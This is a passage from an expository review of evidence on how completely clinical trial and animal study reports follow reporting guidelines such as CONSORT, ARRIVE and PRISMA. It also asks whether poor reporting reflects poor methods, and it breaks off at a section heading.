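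Without the details of the sample size calculation, a reader can't tell whether a trial with a non-significant result was planned to detect a realistic benefit or an implausibly large one, or whether a trial that stopped at 150 patients had reached its target. Whether it stopped early matters because repeated checks of accumulating data produce false positives. According to Hopewell and colleagues, five looks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to about 19% unless the investigators adjust for them. They cite a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, in which 28 reports omitted the planned sample size and 48 did not say whether a stopping rule had informed the decision.

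The recent evidence on adherence is weaker for sample size than for concealment. The 45% given earlier for December 2006 is old and based on lenient scoring. Hopewell and colleagues write that many reviews since have found that few authors explain their sample size. They also cite recent surveys of particular fields in which two thirds of trials did not completely define the primary outcome. In those trials, readers can't be sure what outcome the sample size calculation was based on.

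### Harms

Only one item in the 2001 version of CONSORT concerned harms. *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (Ioannidis, Evans and colleagues, 2004) extended CONSORT with ten recommendations. Authors should define each adverse event, explain how and when they collected information on harms, and describe any rules for stopping the trial because of harms. For each group, they should report how many patients withdrew because of harms and the risk of each event by type and severity.

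*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced the extension with changes to the main checklist. It modified 13 items, mostly to cover harms as well as benefits, and added three. Authors must now explain how they identified harms they had not specified in advance, give a reason for leaving any outcome out of the article and say where readers can find the data, and report zero events if they observed no harms.

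CONSORT 2025 adopted part of this, and six of its items mention harms, compared with two in 2010. Authors must state how they defined and assessed harms, including whether they did so systematically, for example by asking every patient the same questions. They must also report "all harms or unintended events in each group". The 2010 item covered only "important" harms, which left authors to decide what was important. Hopewell and colleagues strongly discourage reporting only harms above a threshold, such as events that affected at least 5% of patients.

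A typical inadequate sentence about harms is "The treatment was safe and well tolerated." An adequate report needs at least one sentence on methods and another on results, as in this invented example: "At each monthly visit, a nurse who did not know the patient's treatment asked about falls, dizziness and nausea. Falls occurred in 14 of 150 patients in the treatment group and 6 of 148 in the control group, and three patients, all in the treatment group, withdrew because of them."

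Readers can't interpret a low count of harms unless they know how and when the investigators looked for them. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause a dangerous fall in platelets 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. The investigators looked for this reaction on days 1 to 5 after surgery, so they would have missed most cases. A report that gave only the number of cases would have made the drug look safer than it was.

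Adherence to the 2004 extension varied widely. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) compared seven reviews of almost 800 trials. The share of trials that adequately described how investigators collected harms data ranged from 10% for hypertension trials to 89% for drug trials in six leading general journals. Differences in scoring probably explain some of this gap, since only one person assessed the hypertension trials. Junqueira and colleagues' later overview of 522 trials found that reporting ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the item, and was only slightly better in trials published after the extension.

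The most detailed recent figures come from Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis*. They checked 187 trials, published in dermatology journals from 2020 to 2025, for 12 details. The median trial reported six.

| Detail of harms reporting | Psoriasis trials that reported it |
|---|---|
| Severity of the events | 74% |
| Comparison between groups | 68% |
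| How the investigators identified events | 63% |
| Withdrawals because of harms | 53% |
| Who assessed the events | 42% |
| Types of serious events | 39% |
| Standard dictionary used to classify events | 32% |
| Whether the events resolved | 27% |
| When the events began | 20% |
| How doctors managed the events | 16% |

The lowest figure is a poor measure of adherence, because no item in the 2022 checklist explicitly covers how doctors managed harms. The comparison over time is also weak. Yang and colleagues found no significant improvement between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, and the share of trials that reported who assessed the events fell by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 33). But that fall was the only significant change among 12 comparisons, and the updated guideline came out only in April 2023, so many authors in the later group must have written their articles without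 it.

Two reviews of psychedelic treatments found similar gaps. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* scored eight trials on the 2022 items, and *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions* scored 24 trials on the 2004 items. Median adherence was 50% in both reviews.

### Four explanations

Each of the common explanations for these gaps predicts a different pattern.

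| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The investigators did not do the work | Gaps in steps that someone must take before or during the trial; authors who are asked directly admit that they did not take them |
| Authors do not know what the item means | Authors write something, but it answers a different question; specific requests produce the right information |
| The truth is unflattering | Nearly all published descriptions show good practice; protocols and databases contain less favourable facts |
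| There is no space | Authors omit long items and include short ones; the gaps close when they can use online supplements |

Sample size seems the item most likely to be missing because researchers never did the work. When the Nature journals required papers on animal studies to address sample size, most of the papers that complied did not describe a calculation. At *Medicina Clínica*, the statistician's questions about sample size often came too late to help. However, these were mostly animal and observational studies. Researchers running a randomised trial are more likely to have needed a calculation for a funder or ethics committee, so more of them may have done one without publishing it.

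Some gaps in harms reporting may also exist because the work was never done. In *Incremental efficacy systematic review and meta-analysis of psilocybin-for-depression RCTs*, none of the trials described a plan for monitoring harms with rules for stopping the trial, though almost all reported deaths and serious events. Investigators can still count deaths after a trial ends, when it is too late to write a stopping rule. Missing work explains gaps in reporting allocation concealment less well, since researchers who checked protocols found that assignments had been concealed in some trials whose papers didn't mention it.

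Poor reporting of allocation concealment looks more like a problem of understanding. Authors often write something about it, but describe related details instead, such as how they generated the sequence or whom they blinded. In the *BMJ Open* trial, when an expert told authors exactly what was missing, concealment was among the items that improved most. The misread items in the qualitative synthesis by Harwood and colleagues also fit this explanation.

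Misunderstanding could affect the reporting of harms too, because the 2004 recommendations combined several requests in single items. One item covered how, when and how intensively investigators collected the data, how they decided whether the treatment had caused an event, and when they would stop the trial. Junqueira and colleagues found that such items caused difficulty. But only 20% of the psoriasis trials reported when the events began, even though that request is easy to understand.

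Many authors may never have seen the checklist items on harms. More than 500 journals endorse CONSORT, but according to Junqueira and colleagues only a small fraction endorse its extensions. The GoodReports team had hoped to put the harms extension into its writing templates, but Struthers and colleagues report that the extension's licence was too restrictive and that combining guidelines made the templates unwieldy. CONSORT 2025 moves harms items into the main checklist, which should help. The psoriasis trials are too early to show whether it does, because they were published no later than July 2025, three months after the new checklist.

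The evidence that authors hide unflattering facts is strongest for results and changes of plan. Hopewell and colleagues cite two comparisons of trial protocols with the published articles, covering 150 trials. The primary outcome differed in 62% of the reports in one comparison and 40% of the trials in the other, yet none of the articles mentioned a change. The authors had this information and could have disclosed it in a sentence. For harms, Junqueira and colleagues cite evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. A reanalysis of patient data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, also found important harms that the articles had not disclosed.

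These findings also show a limit of scoring by item. An article can get credit for reporting deaths even if it omits some of them.

It is unclear why so many trials leave out details of allocation concealment. In one of the studies that Hopewell and colleagues cite, 85% of trials gave too little information, 14% had an adequate mechanism, and about 1% described an inadequate one. We would expect this result if investigators with poor methods kept quiet, but also if nearly all investigators concealed assignments properly and most forgot to mention it. Embarrassment probably explains some of the omissions, since some authors in the qualitative synthesis were afraid of looking worse.

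A wish to hide unfavorable results can't explain the pattern in the psoriasis trials. The severity of adverse events and the number of withdrawals can both make a treatment look bad, yet more than half of the trials reported each. Only 32% named the dictionary they used to classify events, though few researchers would have a reason to hide it.

Lack of space doesn't explain leaving out the dictionary either, because naming it takes one word. Concealment and sample size need only a few sentences each. Most trials also left out when each event began and whether it resolved. Space is a more plausible reason there, since a drug trial may record hundreds of events, but Yang and colleagues found these details missing even after searching the online supplements, which have plenty of room.

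Abstracts have less room for harms because journals limit them to a few hundred words. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, only 10 of 58 abstracts adequately summarised the trial, including its results on both benefits and harms. However, while all 58 articles gave the scientific background, only 11 stated an objective or hypothesis about harms, which would have taken one more sentence in the introduction.

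## Does a complete report mean a well-conducted study?

Investigators can use good methods and fail to report them, or fully report bad ones. This gives four combinations:

| | Full report | Poor report |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound methods** | The researchers who lined their envelopes with foil against strong light, and described doing so | Cancer trials that assigned patients through a central office, in papers that didn't mention it |
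| **Unsound methods** | Animal studies in the Nature journals whose authors stated that they had not worked blinded | "Randomised" trials in Chinese journals whose authors had not used a random method and didn't describe what they had done |

A complete report lets readers tell a sound study from an unsound one. If the report is incomplete, they can do so only by checking the protocol or asking the investigators.

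### Sound methods that papers left out

*Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) examined 56 trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada. It compared 58 papers on the trials with the protocols and the group's own records. Every trial had assigned patients through a central office, which Soares and colleagues counted as adequate allocation concealment, but only 24 of the papers (41%) reported the concealment.

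The gap was even wider for sample size. The investigators had calculated it in advance for 76% of the trials, but only 16% of the papers reported a calculation. About 35 of the 49 papers that omitted the calculation therefore came from trials that had made one. The papers were much better at reporting dropouts, which 91% of them covered, the same share as the records.

These trials were probably better than most. Each protocol had to pass reviews by the group's members, its statisticians and the National Cancer Institute before the trial could start. Handoll (2004), in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, replied that such an established and well-informed group was likely to run its trials well, and that methods were not good in all disciplines. Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials*, examined 429 trials and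 reached the same conclusion as Soares and colleagues. However, those trials all came from eight cancer groups sponsored by the same institute, so the larger number adds little evidence about other fields.

In *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment*, Devereaux and colleagues (2004) asked investigators directly whether they had concealed the assignments. They got answers on 98 trials, 55% of which had been published without any statement about concealment. Of the authors who had left it out, 96% said they had concealed the assignments (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%).

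Missing information about blinding was harder to interpret. A reader who assumed that unreported blinding hadn't been done would usually be right about participants but wrong about outcome assessors. Among authors who hadn't reported whether the assessors were blinded, 79% said the assessors had been. Among those who hadn't reported whether participants were blinded, only 20% (7% to 41%) said the participants had been, perhaps because authors who had used a placebo usually mentioned it.

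Investigators may not answer questions about their own trials accurately. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols and the published reports* (Pildal, Chan and colleagues, 2005) cites two surveys in which 86% and 80% of investigators denied having unreported outcomes although their protocols showed otherwise. Devereaux and colleagues had argued that investigators who admitted to a lack of blinding would also be honest about concealment. Pildal and colleagues disagreed, arguing that failing to conceal assignments is harder to admit because it is inexcusable, whereas blinding is sometimes impossible.

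### Protocols as vague as the papers

Pildal and colleagues used protocols, so they didn't have to rely on authors' honesty, and their sample was broader than a single research network. They examined 102 published trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Under strict criteria close to Cochrane's, the papers for 96 of the trials were unclear about allocation concealment. The protocols described adequate concealment for 15 of those 96 trials and inadequate concealment for one, and were also unclear for the other 80.

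The researchers then applied looser criteria, under which "sealed envelopes" was enough. This left 83 trials whose papers were unclear about concealment, 33 of which had adequate concealment according to their protocols. The researchers also describe two smaller surveys of investigators, by Hill and colleagues and by Liberati and colleagues, with very different results.

| Papers that left concealment unclear | Source of the missing information | Adequate concealment |
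|---|---|---|
| 34 papers examined by Soares and colleagues | Protocols and the group's records | 100% |
| 56 trials examined by Devereaux and colleagues | Authors' answers | 96% |
| 32 trials examined by Hill and colleagues | Authors' answers | 78% |
| 47 trials examined by Liberati and colleagues | Authors' answers | 23% |
| 83 trials examined by Pildal and colleagues, loose criteria | Protocols | 40% |
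| 96 trials examined by Pildal and colleagues, strict criteria | Protocols | 16% |

Part of this range comes from different definitions of adequate concealment. Liberati and colleagues accepted only central randomisation. In Copenhagen, 17 trials used central randomisation, but none met the strict criteria, partly because no protocol or paper stated that the central staff could not see the sequence. Soares and colleagues gave full credit for central randomisation, so they would probably have passed all 17.

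The Copenhagen percentages are also minimums, because a vague protocol, like a vague paper, doesn't show that the investigators used a bad method. Under the loose criteria, only one of the 83 protocols described inadequate concealment, so if investigators followed their protocols, the true share with adequate concealment could be from 40% to 99%. Pildal and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that many of the vague trials had a real problem, and they found some signs of this. For example, 14 protocols revealed the block size to anyone who read them.

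### "Randomised" trials that were not randomised

*Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (2009) provides the clearest evidence of unsound methods behind poor reports. The researchers found 3,137 reports of apparent randomised trials on 20 common diseases, published from 1994 to mid-2005. After removing duplicates, they tried to telephone an author of each of the remaining 3,054 and interviewed 2,235. Only 207 of those 2,235 trials (9.3%) had used an accepted method of randomisation, or 6.8% of all 3,054.

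Most of the authors had made an honest mistake. The interviewers judged that 1,913 did not understand randomisation and that 115 understood it but had called their study randomised anyway. They introduced themselves as students working on a review and asked the authors to describe their method, which gave no hint of the correct answer. This may explain why these authors disclosed so much more than those who talked to Devereaux and colleagues.

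The researchers' criteria were strict in one respect, as they rejected coin tosses made in the participant's presence even though a coin toss is random. The sample also left out some leading Chinese journals and is now more than twenty years old. Even so, these reports falsely described their studies as randomised, and an assessor scoring whether each paper identified its study as randomised would have given them credit for it.

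Such contradictions were much rarer in Copenhagen, where the protocol and the paper named conflicting methods of concealment in 4 of the 102 trials. In *Reporting on blinding in trial protocols and corresponding publications*, Hróbjartsson, Pildal and colleagues (2009) studied 73 trials approved by the same committees in the same years and found that protocols and papers seldom disagreed about blinding.

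### Poor reporting and exaggerated effects

If papers that don't mention concealment come from a mixture of sound and unsound trials, those trials should exaggerate treatment effects, but by less than trials known to be unsound. The 1995 comparison of 250 trials described earlier fits this prediction. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated effects by 41%, and trials with unclear concealment by 30%. If poor concealment caused all of this exaggeration, about two thirds of the unclear trials would have been inadequately concealed (the logarithm of 0.70 divided by the logarithm of 0.59). This is only a rough guide, because both percentages are uncertain and more recent research puts the average distortion much lower.

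It also assumes that poor concealment is the cause. Trials that report concealment badly may have other weaknesses, as Pildal and colleagues acknowledge. Mhaskar and colleagues could examine this because they had both the papers and the protocols. They measured effects as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups. Trials whose papers reported concealment poorly had effects 6% larger (ratio of hazard ratios 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99). But when the researchers judged quality by what investigators had planned in the protocols, they found no association between quality and effect size.

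One explanation is that poor reporting was a marker for something else, such as the age of the trial. Another is that the second analysis had little chance of finding anything, because few of these trials had bad methods to compare with the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that poor concealment is harmless. Mhaskar and colleagues also say that poor reporting of blinding exaggerated effects by 24%, with a ratio of 1.24. That ratio and the 0.94 for concealment are on opposite sides of 1, so they can't both be exaggerations unless the researchers calculated them differently.

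*Adequacy and reporting of allocation concealment* compared the statistical significance of results from trials in four general medical journals. The average *P* value was 0.022 for inadequately concealed trials and 0.052 for adequately concealed ones. The odds of a significant result were 1.8 times as high with inadequate concealment, but the confidence interval (0.8 to 3.7) is consistent with no difference.

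Trials with poor reports seem to show somewhat larger effects on average. This is a reason for caution about a group of such trials, but it is only weak evidence about whether any one of them was badly run.

### What 20,920 Cochrane ratings show about methods

Each comparison with protocols or authors covers one set of trials, so none can show whether methods have improved. Researchers have used risk of bias ratings to study that question. Dechartres and colleagues collected the ratings of 20,920 trials from 2,001 Cochrane reviews published between March 2011 and September 2014. The trials had appeared in 3,136 journals since 1986. The researchers treated an "unclear" rating as a sign of poor reporting and a "high risk" rating as a sign of inadequate methods.

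| Allocation concealment | 1986–90 | 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 70.1% | 44.6% |
| High risk (inadequate) | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Low risk (adequate), by subtraction | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| High risk, as a share of trials that were not unclear | 32.7% | 11.6% |

The second row gives high-risk trials as a share of all trials, and the last row gives them as a share of the trials reviewers could judge. In 1986–90, reviewers could judge 29.9% of trials (100 − 70.1), and 9.8 divided by 29.9 is about 33%. In 2011–14, they could judge 55.4%, and 6.4 divided by 55.4 is 11.6%. Inadequate concealment therefore fell by about a third as a share of all trials, and by almost two thirds as a share of those reviewers could judge.

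Neither measure shows how common inadequate concealment really was. The share of all trials would be correct only if every unclear trial had adequate concealment, and the share of clearly reported trials would be correct for all trials only if concealment was inadequate equally often in the unclear ones. In a published reply to a critic, Dechartres explained that the team had excluded unclear trials because reviewers can rate a trial as high risk only if it is reported adequately, and because the falling number of unclear trials could confound the trend. This is a good reason not to rely on the first measure alone, but we still don't know what the investigators in the excluded trials did.

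The true share of trials with inadequate concealment is:

*I* = *H* + *q* × *U*

Some of the trials rated unclear may have used inadequate methods, but we don't know how many. If none did, the share of all trials with inadequate methods was 9.8% in 1986–90 and 6.4% in 2011–14. If all did, it was 79.9% in 1986–90 and 51.0% in 2011–14. The true proportion could be anywhere between these extremes and could differ between the two periods, so methods could have improved greatly, stayed the same or got worse.

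If *q* stayed constant, methods improved, whatever the value of *q*. With *q* at 20%, for example, inadequate concealment would have fallen from 23.8% of trials to 15.3%. But *q* may well have risen. Once journals start asking for details, investigators with good methods can easily supply them, so the trials that still omit them may increasingly be those with poor methods. If *q* rose from 20% to 39%, inadequate concealment would have stayed at 23.8%, and the whole change in the ratings would have come from reporting.

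Some improvement seems more likely than none, because *q* would have had to nearly double in this example to cancel it out. Researchers could estimate *q* by repeating the Copenhagen study with protocols from two periods, if enough of the protocols were clear.

The ratings for other safeguards changed less, apart from those for sequence generation.

| High-risk trials | Share of all, 1986–90 | Share of all, 2011–14 | Share of clearly reported, 1986–90 | Share of clearly reported, 2011–14 |
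|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 4.6% | 3.2% | 14.8% | 4.6% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 31.0% | 36.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 24.0% | 20.3% | 42.0% | 30.6% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 19.8% | 14.5% | 28.3% | 18.7% |

Blinding of participants became less common by both measures. The shift from drug trials toward surgery, described earlier, may explain this better than carelessness.

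How the trials were selected and rated adds further uncertainty. If reviewers excluded trials for bad methods, inadequate concealment would look rarer than it was. Some reviewers also emailed investigators, who would have been harder to reach in 2012 about a 1988 trial than about a recent one, so older trials could look less clear even if their papers were no worse. Few of the trials came from journals in languages other than English, where the ratings were much worse. Reviewers rated 73.7% of those trials unclear and 12.5% high risk, so nearly half of the ones they could judge had inadequate concealment.

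### Ratings by machine

Vinkers and colleagues examined far more trials, 176,620, using a program called RobotReviewer to estimate the risk of bias from each paper's text. Between 1990–95 and 2010–18, the average risk fell from 62.8% to 50.9% for allocation concealment and from 54.0% to 36.4% for sequence generation. The risk for blinding of outcome assessors fell by about five percentage points, but the risk for blinding of participants and staff has risen since 2000.

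Vinkers and colleagues interpret these trends as a gradual improvement in methods. But the program puts "high" and "unclear" risk in one category, so a trial moves into the "low" category if its investigators start concealing assignments or if they merely start reporting that they do. These data are therefore less informative about methods than the Cochrane ratings, which at least separate "high" from "unclear" risk.

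The program also makes many errors. Compared with Cochrane reviewers' ratings of 19,058 trials, it was correct about concealment 70.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. It flagged 69.3% of the trials that reviewers had rated high or unclear, and 27.5% of those they had rated low. Errors like these make a trend look smaller than it is. In the ratings collected by Dechartres and colleagues, the share of trials rated high or unclear fell from 79.9% to 51.0%, or 28.9 points. A program with these error rates would show a fall of only about 12 points (28.9 × (0.693 − 0.275)), which is what Vinkers and colleagues found. The comparison is inexact because their first period is later and they averaged estimated probabilities rather than counting flagged trials. The match suggests that the two studies are compatible, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the program learned from human ratings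 of the same kind.

### Does having to report a method make researchers adopt it?

CONSORT's developers hoped that having to disclose weak methods would discourage investigators from using them. An article in the James Lind Library makes the related argument that investigators may neglect an important step unless it has a name that draws attention to it. Soares and colleagues also expected CONSORT to improve the conduct of trials, because it highlights much of what investigators need to do.

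Their own data show that good methods don't depend on CONSORT. The radiotherapy group concealed assignments in every trial, including those from before 1996, but left this out of most of its papers. Adequate reporting doesn't guarantee good methods either. In *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials*, 62 of 74 papers met the researchers' standard for adequate reporting, yet 37 of the 74 trials had at least one avoidable design flaw. Since only 12 trials were inadequately reported, at least 25 of the 62 adequately reported ones had such a flaw. Reporting requirements could still improve methods on average.

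The most suggestive evidence in favour comes from the Nature journals, where the share of animal studies reporting that investigators were blinded rose from 4% to 23% after the checklist became mandatory. But some investigators had presumably already been working blinded without reporting it, and many of the experiments must have been finished, or nearly finished, before the researchers saw the checklist.

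Oversight before a study begins may matter more. In the Chinese sample, all the trials of drugs awaiting approval were properly randomised, and they had needed the national drug regulator's permission to start. The radiotherapy group's protocols also went through several reviews before any patient enrolled. But drug companies and national cancer networks also have more money and statisticians than a small hospital, so these examples can't show that the oversight made the difference.

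A proper test would have to measure what investigators did without relying on the paper. Eight of the nine randomised experiments on reporting could not have done this because they began after the studies being reported were over. The ninth, which concerned trial protocols, scored only what authors had written.

Timing could help separate better conduct from better reporting. A journal's new requirement can immediately change how authors describe a finished trial, but it can change conduct only in trials that haven't finished, and concealment only for patients who haven't yet enrolled. Researchers could group trials by starting date and use protocols and trial records to check how investigators concealed the assignments. If the requirement improved conduct, concealment should become more common among trials that started after it, but not among older trials published at the same time.

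Researchers could also compare the characteristics of each trial's groups at the start. Chance produces some imbalance in any trial, and few imbalances would be as obvious as the age gap between one surgeon's two groups in the hernia trial. But across hundreds of trials, poor concealment should produce more large imbalances than chance would, and researchers could see whether that excess shrinks after a requirement takes effect.

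A funder could run the most direct test by randomly choosing some of the trials it funds and telling their investigators, before enrolment, exactly what they will have to report about concealment. Auditors who don't know which investigators were told could then inspect how each trial assigned its patients.

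## Checklists ticked without being followed, and checklists used as quality scores

Authors sometimes tick checklist items that their articles leave out, so a completed checklist doesn't guarantee that an article contains the information the guideline asks for. Some cite a guideline without following it. Other researchers use guidelines for purposes their developers never intended, such as deciding how to conduct a study or grading the quality of someone else's.

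### Ticked items missing from the article

Some journals publish authors' submitted checklists, so anyone can compare them with the articles. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, did this for 12 randomly chosen trials published in *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* between January 2016 and June 2017. All three journals required a CONSORT checklist.

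Six of the 12 trials needed an extension of CONSORT written for their type of study. Three were cluster trials, which randomise whole groups such as clinics instead of individual patients. Two were pragmatic trials, which test treatments in ordinary care, and one tested a non-drug treatment. None of the six teams used the relevant extension, although all the extensions had been available for more than two years.

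The number of guideline documents may be part of the reason. *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) reports that the original CONSORT checklist fitted on half a page, while the detailed 2025 version takes 12 pages and has 32 extensions. Most trials now need more than one extension, so authors typically must consult four or five documents.

Blanco and colleagues took the six trials with the right checklist and compared the authors' claims with the published articles on six items that matter for judging bias. Only one article matched its checklist on all six. The worst mismatches were on sequence generation, which only one article described adequately, and allocation concealment. One trial's authors ticked the concealment item but wrote only that two researchers made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and picked one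 blindly for each participant. A reader can't tell from this whether the researchers always drew the card before treatment began or could have put it back and drawn another.

Six checklists are too few to estimate precisely what share fully match. The exact 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, runs from under 1% to 64%. But 11 of the 12 trials had either the wrong checklist or at least one mismatch (95% interval 62% to nearly 100%), so faults of some kind were probably common in these journals.

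The standard was also strict, since an article failed to match its checklist if the information for a single item was incomplete or was not in the place listed on the checklist. An article could therefore fail even if most of the author's ticks were accurate.

*Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* (Kocak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2024) examined 117 papers in radiomics, a field that extracts numerical features from medical images. Only seven came with a completed checklist or quality form. Two readers checked these documents against the papers and confirmed a median of 81% of the items. Authors who had scored the quality of their own study gave it an average of 7.2 points more than the two readers did.

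The radiomics result is compatible with one match in six, though it looks much better. If each item has an 81% chance of being accurate, independently of the others, the chance that six items are all accurate is 0.81⁶, or about 28%. We would then expect one or two full matches among six checklists.

### Many more citations, but little change in content

Animal studies in anaesthesia show how much citing a guideline can differ from following it. Fergusson, Avey and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)*, scored 604 articles from four leading anaesthesia journals. The *British Journal of Anaesthesia* and *Anaesthesia* had endorsed ARRIVE, the 2010 guideline for animal research, while *Anesthesiology* and *Anesthesia & Analgesia* had endorsed no such guideline.

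In 59% of the 2014–2016 articles in the endorsing journals, the authors said they had used a reporting guideline, compared with 0.8% in the other two journals. The ratio is 71 (95% confidence interval 17 to 287). The interval is wide because the 0.8% represents only about two articles.

The researchers assessed the content with 21 yes-or-no questions based on a short list of essentials from the US National Institutes of Health. Articles in the endorsing journals more often gave the total number of animals, but less often explained how the investigators had randomly assigned them. Most items showed no significant difference. The 27 articles that cited a guideline were not meaningfully more complete on any item than the 577 that didn't.

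These comparisons could have missed a modest benefit. Only 41 of the recent articles came from endorsing journals, so for an item that half of all articles report, the comparison between endorsing and other journals has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. For the comparison between articles that did and did not cite a guideline, it is about 19 points. Fergusson and colleagues call both comparisons exploratory, and their assessors could see which journal each article came from.

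But the data do rule out that authors who cited ARRIVE generally followed it. Only 10% of all 604 articles reported that the animals were randomised and explained how, 12% fully covered blinding, and 3% fully justified the sample size. If every author who cited a guideline had followed it, at least 59% of the recent articles in the endorsing journals would have reported each of these. A difference that large would have been obvious even among 41 articles.

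### The box-ticking argument

These findings support part of a broader criticism of checklists. A form is much easier to check than an article, so journals tend to check only the form. Authors notice this and put their effort into the form instead. Editors, reviewers and readers then see a completed checklist, assume the article is complete, and read it less critically. If all of this is true, requiring a checklist could make published articles worse.

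There is reasonable evidence that many journals don't compare the completed checklist with the article. In the randomised trial of ARRIVE at *PLOS ONE*, nobody did. The mismatches that Blanco and colleagues found had survived peer review and editing at three journals that required the checklist. Reviewers may not know that checking is their job. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (Hirst and Altman, 2012) looked at the websites of 116 health research journals and found that only 41 gave reviewers any instructions online. That survey is old, and some journals may have sent instructions privately.

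It is harder to show that authors put their effort into the form instead of the article. In the pilot study at *BMJ Open* described earlier, most authors completed the checklist without adding anything to their methods. Interviews with researchers also suggest that many see the checklist as a chore. But nobody has measured how authors divide their time, and authors who want to comply may misunderstand what an item requires.

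Blanco and colleagues give two examples of possible misunderstanding. One article said that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope containing the treatment assignment. Its authors may have thought this described the random sequence, but it doesn't explain how the sequence was generated. The other is the blinding item in CONSORT 2010, which began with "If done". Someone reporting an unblinded trial could reasonably conclude that they had nothing to report, although readers need to know that nobody was blinded. Blanco and colleagues recommended deleting the phrase.

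The distinction matters because clearer wording would help authors who misunderstand an item but not authors who don't care. The *BMJ Open* trial in which an expert listed each manuscript's omissions doesn't show which problem caused them. Authors added much of the missing information, but they may have done so because they now understood what the guideline required or because an editor was now checking.

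The claim that checklists falsely reassure editors has the least support. Blanco and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation for the mismatches they found. Botos (2018), in *Reported use of reporting guidelines among JNCI*, gives some evidence against it from 2,209 submissions to the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, which asked authors whether they had used a reporting guideline. Authors said they had for 53% of the rejected manuscripts and 49% of the others (*P* = 0.47). If this answer had reassured editors, it should have been more common among the manuscripts they didn't reject.

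The evidence is only indirect, because a "yes" on a submission form is less persuasive than a checklist with a page number beside every item. The journal also rejected more than three quarters of submissions before peer review, so most decisions probably depended little on reporting.

Botos also found that peer reviewers, who couldn't see the authors' answers, rated adherence slightly higher when authors had claimed to use a guideline than when they hadn't (3.1 versus 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 5). Clarity ratings were the same in both groups. The difference in adherence may come from the scale, which counted "not applicable" as 0. Authors with no suitable guideline would presumably have answered no, and reviewers would have marked adherence "not applicable". Those zeros would lower the group's average even if its manuscripts were just as complete. The scale also gave "fair" 1 point and "poor"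 2, which makes the averages hard to interpret.

In the randomised ARRIVE trial, *PLOS ONE* accepted about the same share of manuscripts whether or not it had asked for a checklist, so the checklist did not noticeably improve a manuscript's chances. The journal might still have examined the reporting in the checklist group less carefully, but the published articles showed no sign of this, and one item improved. There is therefore little support for the prediction that checklists make articles worse, even though many checklists are inaccurate.

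An experiment could test directly whether a completed checklist falsely reassures reviewers. Researchers could send reviewers a manuscript with known omissions and randomly choose which reviewers also receive a checklist with every item marked as reported. If the checklist reassures reviewers, those who receive it should find fewer of the omissions.

Defenders of checklists can also reply that box-ticking results from weak enforcement, which journals can change. The large gains at the Nature journals, described earlier, came after the journals required a checklist and editors paid closer attention. Blanco and colleagues want journals to decide whether editors, reviewers or trained assistants will check the form. They also suggest that authors update its page numbers before publication, because revision and typesetting change them. This would remind editors to look at the final text and help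 readers find the information. Publishing the checklist also lets others find false claims in it, as the researchers did.

### PRISMA as instructions for doing a review

Some authors misunderstand the purpose of the whole guideline. PRISMA 2020 states that it is not intended to guide how authors conduct a review. But of the 200 randomly sampled reviews that Østengaard and colleagues examined, only 20.5% clearly described using it for reporting. Another 55.5% described using it inadequately, typically to guide the conduct of the review, and the other 24.0% were ambiguous, for example because the authors wrote only that they had followed PRISMA.

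The inadequate descriptions included statements that PRISMA had guided the electronic search, that two authors had extracted data according to it, and that the design of a meta-analysis had followed it. But PRISMA doesn't explain how to do these things. For example, it has an item for naming the databases searched, but no guidance on how to choose them. A team could search two databases when the question needed five, report the search in full, and still miss studies that would have changed the conclusion. PRISMA also has an item for reporting how the authors assessed the risk of bias in the included studies, but it doesn't recommend a tool.

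The study measured what authors wrote, not what they did. A team that reported searching "in accordance with PRISMA" may have planned the search with a librarian and the Cochrane handbook, then cited PRISMA out of habit. Østengaard and colleagues leave open whether reviews with inadequate descriptions also have worse methods. They suggest that authors may mistake PRISMA's list of items to report for a list of preferred methods, and that seeing other reviews describe it this way may have made the practice seem normal.

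The same misuse was less common for STROBE, the guideline for observational studies. *Uses and misuses of the STROBE statement* (da Costa, Cevallos and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 100 articles that cited STROBE. Of the 32 that were observational studies, 26 had used it to guide reporting and three (about 9%) to guide design or conduct. Different teams classified the STROBE and PRISMA citations, but the gap between 9% and the 55.5% for PRISMA is too large to be due to chance.

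Da Costa and colleagues think some STROBE items could help with study design, and that the longer explanatory document could be especially useful to researchers with little training in epidemiology. Relying on a reporting guideline alone to plan a study is risky, though, because researchers can't tell from a list of things to disclose which methods are good enough.

### Scoring a sound study below a flawed one

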